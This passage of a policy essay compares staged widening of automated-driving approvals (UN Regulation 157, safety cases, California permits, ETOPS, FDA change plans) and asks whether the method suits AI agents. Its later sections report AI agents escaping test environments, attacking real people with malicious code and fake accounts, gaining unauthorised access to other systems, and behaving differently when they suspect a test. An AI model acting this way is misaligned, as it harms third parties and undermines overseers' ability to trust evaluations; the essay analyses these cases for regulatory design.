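Suppose the system issues one transition demand per hour of driving. In the assumed German fleet, 250 cars would produce 10,000 hours and 10,000 demands in a year. If one demand in a thousand went unanswered, the logs would show about ten, and the true rate would probably lie between 5 and 18 per 10,000. That is precise enough to distinguish a rare problem from a serious one. If drivers answered every demand, the upper bound would be 3 unanswered demands in 10,000 by the 3/n rule.

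Handovers suit this approach because a 60 km/h system has to hand back control whenever the jam clears, probably more times per hour than a 130 km/h system would on a long journey. The logs would record how long drivers took to take over and how often the car had to stop by itself, under real conditions that no driving simulator reproduces. They would not record how well people drove afterwards. Drivers are also probably more alert after ten minutes in a queue than after two hours of reading at 130 km/h. A good result at 60 km/h would therefore be only weak evidence that a higher limit is safe, but a poor one would be a strong reason not to raise it.

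Hardware reliability could be studied in the same way. Salt, vibration and age affect a camera or radar at any speed, and the recorder logs transition demands caused by system failures. A few winters of driving on German roads could show how often a sensor fails and whether the car detects the failure, but not how reliably the sensor recognises a motorcycle at 150 metres, because in a jam it rarely has a clear view that far.

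Supervised systems could supply some of the missing evidence, as they could for lane changes. A Level 2 car that drives hands-off at 130 km/h meets distant obstacles, fast traffic and spray from lorries, and each correction by its driver may indicate a situation that an ALKS would have to handle alone. The evidence would be indirect, since these cheaper systems may have different sensors and drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily. But it would show how automation copes at motorway speed, which would complement what ALKS cars show about how people behave when they don't have to watch the road.

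WP.29 could have required such data before voting on any speed above 60 km/h. A modest requirement might have been 10,000 hours of logs from cars in use, with limits on the share of demands that went unanswered and the share of handovers caused by faults. Drive Pilot went on sale in 2022, so if 250 owners had taken part, the results could have been ready by about the end of 2023. Manufacturers would have waited longer for settled rules, which might have delayed the 95 km/h version. Drivers would have lost little, since no customer in Germany could use an approved system above 60 km/h until 2025.

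## Other ways to widen an approval

WP.29 raised the ALKS speed limit for every manufacturer at once by changing one number. It required no results from cars in use, and lowering the limit again would take another four-fifths majority. Other regulators have widened permissions differently, and so has WP.29 since June 2026. In some schemes, the manufacturer proposes the limits and has to defend them. In others, the timing of the next step depends on a measured failure rate or a plan agreed beforehand.

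### A safety case instead of a speed limit

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, whether or not a driver has to stand by. It will be UN Regulation No. 185 but is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July, the parties to the 1958 Agreement have six months to object, so it can't take effect before about 30 January 2027. At least 13 of the 60 parties would have to object to stop it.

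A twin text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, serves countries such as the United States and China that do not belong to the 1958 Agreement. Nobody voted against it, though Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country decides how much of it to put into national law. A country that finds it can't adopt it must tell WP.29 why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The technical requirements of the two texts match, so most comments on one apply to the other.

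Neither text seems to contain an equivalent of the 130 km/h limit. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, says the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer describes its system's operational design domain, including places, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic, and then has to show that the system is safe there.

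As part of the proof, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk from development until after the cars are on the road. Both internal and external auditors must check this system. The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the car, which sets out claims about safety, arguments for them and the supporting evidence.

For a system meant to drive at 130 km/h on dry motorways, one claim might be that it stops for any stationary vehicle in its lane. The argument could be that it recognises a vehicle at 180 metres and needs 130 metres to stop, and the evidence would be track runs, sensor recordings and simulations. A reviewer can challenge any of these, for instance by asking what happens on worn tyres. Under Regulation No. 157, the reviewer starts from the 150 metres in the table, and a manufacturer whose system reaches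 that distance has met the range requirement.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-fail tests. Proposals for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggest what authorities may look for instead. If a car crashed during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. The European Commission proposed that user tests include the range of people likely to use the system, not only engineers. This would go further than Regulation No. 157, which does not require tests with real users.

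The reporting duties are also more detailed than those for an ALKS. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three tiers: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. It urged the American regulator to require reporting of the distance driven with the system engaged as well. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' lobby in Washington, feared too many reports and complained that a threshold based on "medical attention" could cover somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

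Crashes are rare, so the drafters are also looking at earlier warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Time to collision scored 0.832. A fleet too small to provide evidence about deaths could produce useful data on these indicators within months. However, the test results come from human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

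#### Changing the operating domain

Suppose a manufacturer has approval for motorways at up to 95 km/h in daylight and wants 130 km/h at night. Under Regulation No. 185, it would revise the description of the domain, identify the new hazards, and add claims and evidence covering them. The authority would assess the revised case and could run its own tests inside the domain, at its boundary or beyond it. The change would not need a vote in Geneva, so its pace would depend on the manufacturer's evidence and one authority's workload.

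There is no settled threshold for how large a change must be before the authority has to review it again. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a practical procedure that would not require full recertification for small adjustments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new drafting group is due to work on system updates and their thresholds, with proposals due by January 2029. Guidance is planned for adoption sooner, in March 2027. The British research group WMG suggested wording for the guidance that includes "no new behaviours or traffic flows density or dynamic element types". This looks like part of a test for whether a new area is similar enough to an old one. If so, it would be useful because it would distinguish driving on another motorway from driving somewhere with cyclists.

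Both the consumer group and the carmakers doubt that anyone can measure whether a system meets the general standard, which is again the competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria and independent review. Without them, it warns, a safety case in the United States could become an "unreviewed" statement by the company about itself. The Alliance argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the text envisages, and that the text sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but its point about capacity is serious. Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, according to a British paper from September 2026.

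A safety case can deal with hazards that the drafters in Geneva never listed, whereas the ALKS rules are strongest on the situations they name. But the result depends more on who assesses the case. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so an approval based on one lenient assessment would be valid in every country that applies the regulation. Withdrawing an approval also follows the Agreement's slow procedure, but an authority might find it easier to start that procedure because it could cite reports from the road that contradict the manufacturer's own claims.

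Regulation No. 157 stays in place. A paper from the Council of the EU lists it among the regulations due for changes at the same June session, and GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) says those changes clarify how older regulations interact with the new automated features. The new regulation, No. 185, also covers features that rely on a driver as a fallback, so a manufacturer of a Level 3 motorway system may be able to choose between meeting known numbers under No. 157 and making its own argument under the new regulation.

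### Permits for one operator at a time

California gives permission to companies instead of vehicle designs. A robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company may test its cars with a safety driver, test them without one and then put them into commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares. The company proposes where, when and how fast its cars will drive, and the DMV's permit sets those conditions. The company applies to amend the permit when it wants to add a city or a kind of road.

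Two companies can therefore have different limits. In September 2021 the DMV allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run driverless cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). On the same day it allowed Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to operate on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph (105 km/h), but with a safety driver on board.

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had objected, and its fire department had counted about 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

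On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its programming required after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the danger to the public and said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed that claim about the video. Two days after the suspension, the company stopped driverless operations across the United States, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxis.

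The manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian further was a fallback, the same kind of action that WP.29 made a condition of driving an ALKS above 60 km/h. The car had misclassified the collision, and it would have done less harm if it had stayed stationary.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. It did not have to change a rule or persuade another government, and the suspension did not affect Waymo's permits. Stopping the cars was also easier because Cruise controlled all of them and could take the whole fleet off the road. A regulator that wanted to stop an ALKS would have to deal with thousands of private owners.

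Waymo kept expanding in steps. The Public Utilities Commission approved service in Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco in March 2024. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area, from the Bay Area and Sacramento down to San Diego. That month Waymo also opened freeway rides to the public, after long offering them only to employees. Its 2021 permit had already covered roads with a 65 mph limit, so in California, too, permission came well before the service.

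The agencies decided each step case by case, based on the company's account of its tests, its safety plan and its conduct so far, not on a published crash rate. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres) of testing at one stage before a company could apply for the next. By the 3/n rule, a crash-free record over that distance would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only faults that cause a crash more often than about once in 27,000 kilometres. That much testing would reveal an immature system but could not show that a good one matched human drivers. The proposal would also have let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, speed, area or weather conditions without suspending the company.

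A robotaxi fleet at least builds up experience quickly. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 91 million kilometres (56.7 million miles) without a human driver in California and other states. That is more than four times the generous estimate of 20 million kilometres for all German ALKS cars over four years.

The EU has limited fleet size without linking the limit to the vehicles' record in use. Since 2022 it has allowed up to 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle under a special scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. It added tests, such as stopping for a small object on a ramp or just beyond a curve. It cites technological and regulatory developments since 2022 as its reasons but gives no figures from vehicles in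 use. A cap on numbers limits the harm while regulators learn, but they did not have to show what they had learned before removing this one, as was also the case with the ALKS.

A permit from the California DMV is not valid in Arizona, let alone in Germany. The 1958 Agreement was designed to avoid this problem. California's agencies also rely heavily on what the operator tells them, as the dispute over the Cruise video showed.

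### Airliners and the engine shutdown rate

In aviation, one type of approval depends on experience. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at single-engine speed, in case the second engine failed before an aircraft that had lost the first could land. The limit forced these aircraft to take longer routes across oceans.

Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s, and regulators began to allow longer distances under a scheme called extended twin-engine operations (ETOPS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2007 it wrote the system into its regulations and made times beyond 180 minutes generally possible. At each step, the worldwide fleet with a given combination of aircraft and engine must keep its 12-month average rate of in-flight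 shutdowns below a set maximum.

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | One shutdown in | Chance that the second engine also stops on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (here 240) | 0.01 | 100,000 hours | 1 in 25,000 |

The last column is the shutdown rate multiplied by the flying time, assuming the first engine stops at the farthest permitted point and the engines fail independently. The permitted time doubles from the first row to the last, but the maximum rate falls to a fifth, so the chance of losing both engines decreases as the permission widens.

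An aircraft type that qualifies through its service record normally needs at least 250,000 engine hours, which is usually enough to distinguish an engine that meets the 180-minute standard from one that meets only the 120-minute standard. An engine that just meets the 180-minute standard would have about five shutdowns in that time, while one that just meets the 120-minute standard would have 12 or 13. The worse engine has about a 1.5 per cent chance of having five or fewer. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline also needed about a year's experience with 120-minute flights before it could go to 180.

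The method works because an engine in cruise runs in much the same way two hours from an airport as one hour from it, so the old shutdown rate is a good guide to the new risk. Shutdowns are also easy to define, and airlines have to report them. For an ALKS, the closest equivalents are sensor failures and unanswered transition demands, but their rates would reflect only part of the risk at a higher speed.

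The calculation fails if the same cause stops both engines, such as bad fuel or a mechanic's repeated mistake. The rules therefore restrict airlines from having one person do the same work on both engines during the same maintenance visit. A shared risk of this kind also led the FAA to reduce a limit. In April 2018 it cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, because compressor blades had cracked. After one engine stops, the other has to work harder, and long running at high thrust was among the conditions that could make its blades crack. The FAA issued a binding order for the aircraft already in service without waiting for the average shutdown rate to pass a threshold. No authority clearly has that power over an approved ALKS that still complies with the text.

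Building a service record takes years, so manufacturers looked for an alternative. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 already approved for 180 minutes. In place of a fleet record, the FAA accepted a programme of design work and testing that included an engine test of 3,000 simulated flights. Experience still counted, because Boeing and the engine makers could draw on a decade of long flights by earlier twin-jets. The exception shows that when waiting becomes expensive, companies push for ways around a requirement for a service record.

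### Change plans agreed in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a poor fit for software that learns from data, since the manufacturer may want to retrain it several times a year. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

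A plan describes the intended changes, includes a protocol for carrying them out and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol sets out which data the company will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. If a version fails the tests, the company cannot release it under the plan. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify, and expects the device to keep its intended use.

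The FDA's 2019 discussion paper illustrates the boundary with software that warns intensive care staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker's plan covers retraining to reduce false alarms without missing more real ones. If the new version does that, the maker can release it. But if the maker wants to advertise that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it has to return to the FDA, because the plan did not cover prediction.

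The standard of evidence is therefore set before the results exist, which makes it harder to lower later to fit them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, a step can take as little time as the retraining and tests. The arrangements for reversing a step are less distinctive. The company can restore an earlier version, and the FDA keeps its usual powers over unsafe devices, including recalls.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system has to go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes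 that were foreseen in the first assessment.

The EU rule gives less protection than the American one where nobody outside the company has reviewed the plan. For many high-risk uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so it may both write the list of permitted changes and judge whether a later change is on it. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the Act doesn't prescribe a test protocol for each planned change, although the updated system must still meet all the requirements. There is also little practical experience with the rule to learn from. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 for most listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

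In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a related proposal to the UN's vehicle experts, a management system for AI in cars that would cover data, model development, testing and control of changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to approve each model update again. They would check the company's process rather than the changed product. This goes further than the FDA's approach, in which plans also name the particular changes.

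Under such a plan, an authority might have approved an ALKS for 60 km/h together with conditions for 80 and 95 km/h: a minimum sensor range for each speed, a maximum share of unanswered transition demands in the logs and a set of track tests. Once the manufacturer met the conditions for 80, it would send out the update and notify the authority, without needing an extension of the type approval. This would be quick, and each step would depend on results from customers' cars. But the authority would have to foresee the hazards of 95 km/h before any car had used the system at 80. The plan would be safer if the authority could stop it whenever the logs contained something unexpected.

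### What each method repairs and adds

These methods can be combined. WP.29 could keep an outer limit for all manufacturers, set maximum failure rates for moving up within it, and leave each manufacturer to justify the rest in a safety case. The hard part would be agreeing on the rates before anyone knew which companies could meet them.

| Method | Who sets the envelope | What opens the next step | Weakness of the ALKS route it repairs | Weakness it adds |
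|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case (No. 185) | Manufacturer proposes, authority accepts | A revised argument with evidence | One set of limits for very different systems | Few fixed numbers, so much depends on the reviewer |
| Operator permit (California) | Company proposes, state agencies decide | Agencies' judgement of tests and conduct | Slow and difficult reversal | No recognition elsewhere, and reliance on the operator's candour |
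| Service record (ETOPS) | Aviation regulator | A failure rate below a set maximum | No operating results needed to widen the rule | Years of waiting, and a poor fit where the next step brings new hazards |
| Change plan (FDA, EU AI Act) | Company proposes; the FDA approves, but under the Act the provider may assess itself | Passing tests fixed in advance (FDA), or being on the list of foreseen changes (Act) | A separate application for every planned change | Nobody outside may check a step, and the plan covers only what its authors foresaw |

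## Whether the model suits AI systems

Regulation No. 157 is attractive as a model because an authority can check whether a particular car meets it, for example by testing whether the car stops for a motorcycle at 130 km/h. The authority does not have to settle how far to trust unsupervised driving machines in general, which nobody can do. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser, a company's files or a bank account. Governments and companies could widen the permissions of these agents as WP.29 did for automated lane keeping, in steps with conditions that each product has to meet.

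Writers on AI have often borrowed the SAE levels of driving automation, but none seems to have compared the 2022 amendment with the permissions of AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes the comparison with road traffic no further than the title. The argument for copying the ALKS method is therefore a reconstruction that no author has defended in this form. It needs seven premises:

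1. Somebody can write the permission as a measurable limit.
2. The risk changes with the limit in a known way.
3. Tests before approval predict behaviour in use.
4. The system in use remains the one that the authority approved.
5. The approver can see the evidence and can refuse.
6. The process keeps pace with the technology.
7. Somebody can reverse a step before it does serious harm.

Regulation No. 157 itself doesn't fully meet all of these premises. It has a clear numerical speed limit and an authority that can refuse permission, but withdrawing an approval is slow, and driving in traffic jams is weak evidence of how a system will drive at 130 km/h. An AI system that doesn't meet one premise might still suit the method if the regulator can compensate for it.

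### A limit on the model or on its actions

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something close to a speed limit for AI models. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text consists of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token that actually comes next some probability p. The score is

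log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If the score uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent.

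Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed limits of this kind a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Unlike the ALKS amendment, the proposal requires a result before anyone raises the limit, but the amendment set a number and had the force of law.

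The main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well, such as writing code that works. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But it argued that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

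OpenAI's models support the first of these points. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, yet scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's pretraining score would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that time.

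Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released over 18 months, and predicted each one's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. On these figures the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and perhaps slow it less, since companies would put more effort into whatever remained unrestricted. Halving it might still be worthwhile, as Ivanov says.

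One such number has already become less useful to regulators. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. When legislators drafted the Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of the computing used in training, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models. Caputo (2025) warned of this early on in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering.

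Comparing scores between companies is a smaller difficulty. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and the logarithms add up to −1,200 for both. If one splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 1,750, their scores are 0.80 and 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

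Cheating is harder to rule out for AI systems than for cars. An authority can check a car's speed with a stopwatch, but a developer could make a model worse at predicting text while hardly affecting what it can do. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to distort than perplexity.

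A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by limiting what a system may do instead of how capable it is. For an agent, the permission could set which tools it may use, how much it may spend and how long it may work before a person checks the result. These limits apply however the developer trained the model, and software outside the model can enforce them. For example, a bank can refuse any payment above €500. Such limits are also closer to Regulation No. 157, which restricts how fast a car may drive itself rather than how powerful its computer may be.

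Limits on actions have gaps too. An agent can get around a limit on task length by splitting a long task into short ones, and permission to use a web browser covers almost anything a person can do online. The method works best with a short list of specific actions.

### What a higher limit adds

Simple arithmetic shows that a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 15 more metres to stop from 100 km/h than from 90 km/h. Nobody can calculate in the same way what an AI system will be able to do at a given perplexity. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when scores reach 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

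According to Stanciuc, earlier improvements brought fluent conversation, then expert-level hacking, then results on open problems in mathematics. Each of these abilities calls for different precautions. A regulator deciding whether to allow 0.70 would not know what the model might be able to do, so it would not know which tests to require.

The same was true of parts of the ALKS amendment. The drafters could calculate a braking distance from physics, but not the time that a distracted driver needs to take over. A regulator could also let a developer train the model, find out what it can do and only then decide how customers may use it. This is a reasonable answer where the danger comes from customers, but it doesn't help with harm during training or testing. Agents have already caused some harm of this kind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI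 agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models.

The risk is much easier to calculate for some limits on actions. An agent that may make ten payments a day of up to €500 each can lose at most €5,000 a day through payments, and doubling the limit doubles the possible loss. This makes money an unusually good unit for a permission. It is better than speed in one respect, because a speed limit does not cap the possible damage.

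Tools differ from speed because they can be combined. An agent that can read customer files and send emails might leak the files, but it would not if it had no access to them or no way to send anything out. Five tools make 10 possible pairs and ten tools make 45, so the number of combinations to examine grows much faster than the number of tools. Adding a tool is more like permitting lane changes than like adding 10 km/h, and an authority should treat it as a separate permission.

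### Tests and behaviour in use

A car brakes the same way whether or not an examiner is watching, unless someone has programmed it not to. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. An AI model can detect signs of a test without being programmed to, and may then act differently.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, leaving them connected to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused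 the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's researchers then replayed the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less striking results.

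AISI (2026) also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If training explains it, customers should see the improvement too, but if awareness does, the newer models might behave worse where they see no sign of a test. The attack rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a regulator that relied on it could approve a model that attacks less only because it recognises tests.

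Mythos Preview, an earlier model, showed the same problem. It privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that this happened most in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those in which it might resist a shutdown.

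Testers can make tests harder to recognise. AISI has simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models suspected a test substantially less often than with the open-source tool AISI had started from. AISI also ran the simulation with tasks taken from its own staff's use of such an agent, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the set-up.

Bad test results are still informative when good ones are doubtful. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation. A failed test can therefore justify refusing a permission, but a pass is not enough to justify granting a wide one. The doubt about passes matters less when testing for ordinary mistakes. A model that misreads the total on a smudged invoice will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test,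 so tests are a better guide to an agent's competence than to its honesty.

The exercise also differed from type approval because AISI switched off safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases, to find out what the model itself could do. An approval authority tests the whole car, including its fallback. The equivalent for an agent would be a test of the complete product, with its payment limits and monitors in place. An authority would need both kinds of test, since safeguards can fail.

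### Knowing which system is running

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an ALKS must go back to the authority. AI developers replace their models far more often than carmakers replace an automated driving system. Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. AISI's results show how much the rate of misconduct can vary from one model to the next, so a good record for one version is weak evidence that its successor will behave well.

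An agent can also change while its underlying model stays the same, so the model name on an approval certificate would not change either. The company using the agent may rewrite its standing instructions, connect a new tool or switch off a monitor. Some agents keep notes from earlier tasks, so something they read in March may affect what they do in December.

The remedy is an identifier like the R157SWIN that covers the model's exact version and the agent's instructions, tools, stored notes and safeguards. A change to any of these would give the agent a new identifier and require a new assessment, unless a change plan agreed in advance covered it. Storing old tasks makes the assessment much easier. Unlike a carmaker, which can't send a new car through last year's traffic, a company can test a new version of its agent overnight on last year's invoices.

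Widening permissions in steps depends on somebody controlling the software. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, users can retrain it and remove its safeguards, so approval of the original gives little assurance about the modified copies. An authority could still approve a company's agent built on such a model, because that company is responsible for what it runs.

### Who can look and who can refuse

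METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used internal data that Anthropic shared for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

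Type approval allows this kind of secrecy, since only the authority sees a carmaker's most detailed safety analyses. But the authority can withhold approval, and the car can't go on sale without it. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic doesn't need METR's permission to release a model.

Outside access is useful even without that power, because preparing records for outsiders can reveal problems that a company's own search missed. In a separate review, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August 2026 while gathering material that the company was obliged to share with METR. Those transcripts included a fourth case, from January.

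By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to type approval, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have nothing comparable to the ALKS requirements to test models against.

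Companies that use agents don't have to wait for Congress. A bank's risk department can read every log of an agent the bank runs and can refuse it access to customers' accounts. Such a department is less independent than a public authority, but for permissions that mainly affect the company's own money, it has the access and power the method requires.

### Two years or sixty days

The 130 km/h amendment took 23 months from Germany's proposal to the vote, or 21 from GRVA's first discussion of it. The cars hardly changed in that time, but AI models would have changed a great deal.

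Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the scores that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the older rate, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years, more than enough time for a procedure like WP.29's. At the newer rate, it would take about eight months. In 23 months, the score would fall by 0.30, past the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities and far below the score of any model the delegates could have examined when they started.

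The newer rate is based on less than a year of data, and OpenAI measured it on a small sample of text from its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but the blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this. Even if the true rate were half as high, the two-year procedure would be too slow.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That is between an eighth and a twelfth of the time the ALKS amendment took. The wait would allow some weeks of testing and careful use, but unlike an evidence gate, which stays closed until the results are in, it would end on a fixed date whatever anyone had learned.

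In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to a gate because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and nobody is likely to find out soon. A gate that requires such evidence could stay closed for years, with growing pressure on the companies to weaken the milestone. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power or delays before deployment, which don't depend on anyone's ability to judge a model.

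The timing is more favourable for everyday permissions. Changing the rule took WP.29 years, but an authority could have approved a faster car under the existing rule in much less time. A regulator of AI agents could likewise set the conditions for several steps at once, then decide each step using evidence about the particular agent. After 10,000 tasks without a serious error, the 3/n rule puts the rate of serious errors below about 3 in 10,000, and a busy agent may complete that many tasks in days. Getting useful data from the first ALKS cars would have taken a year or more.

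### Undoing a step

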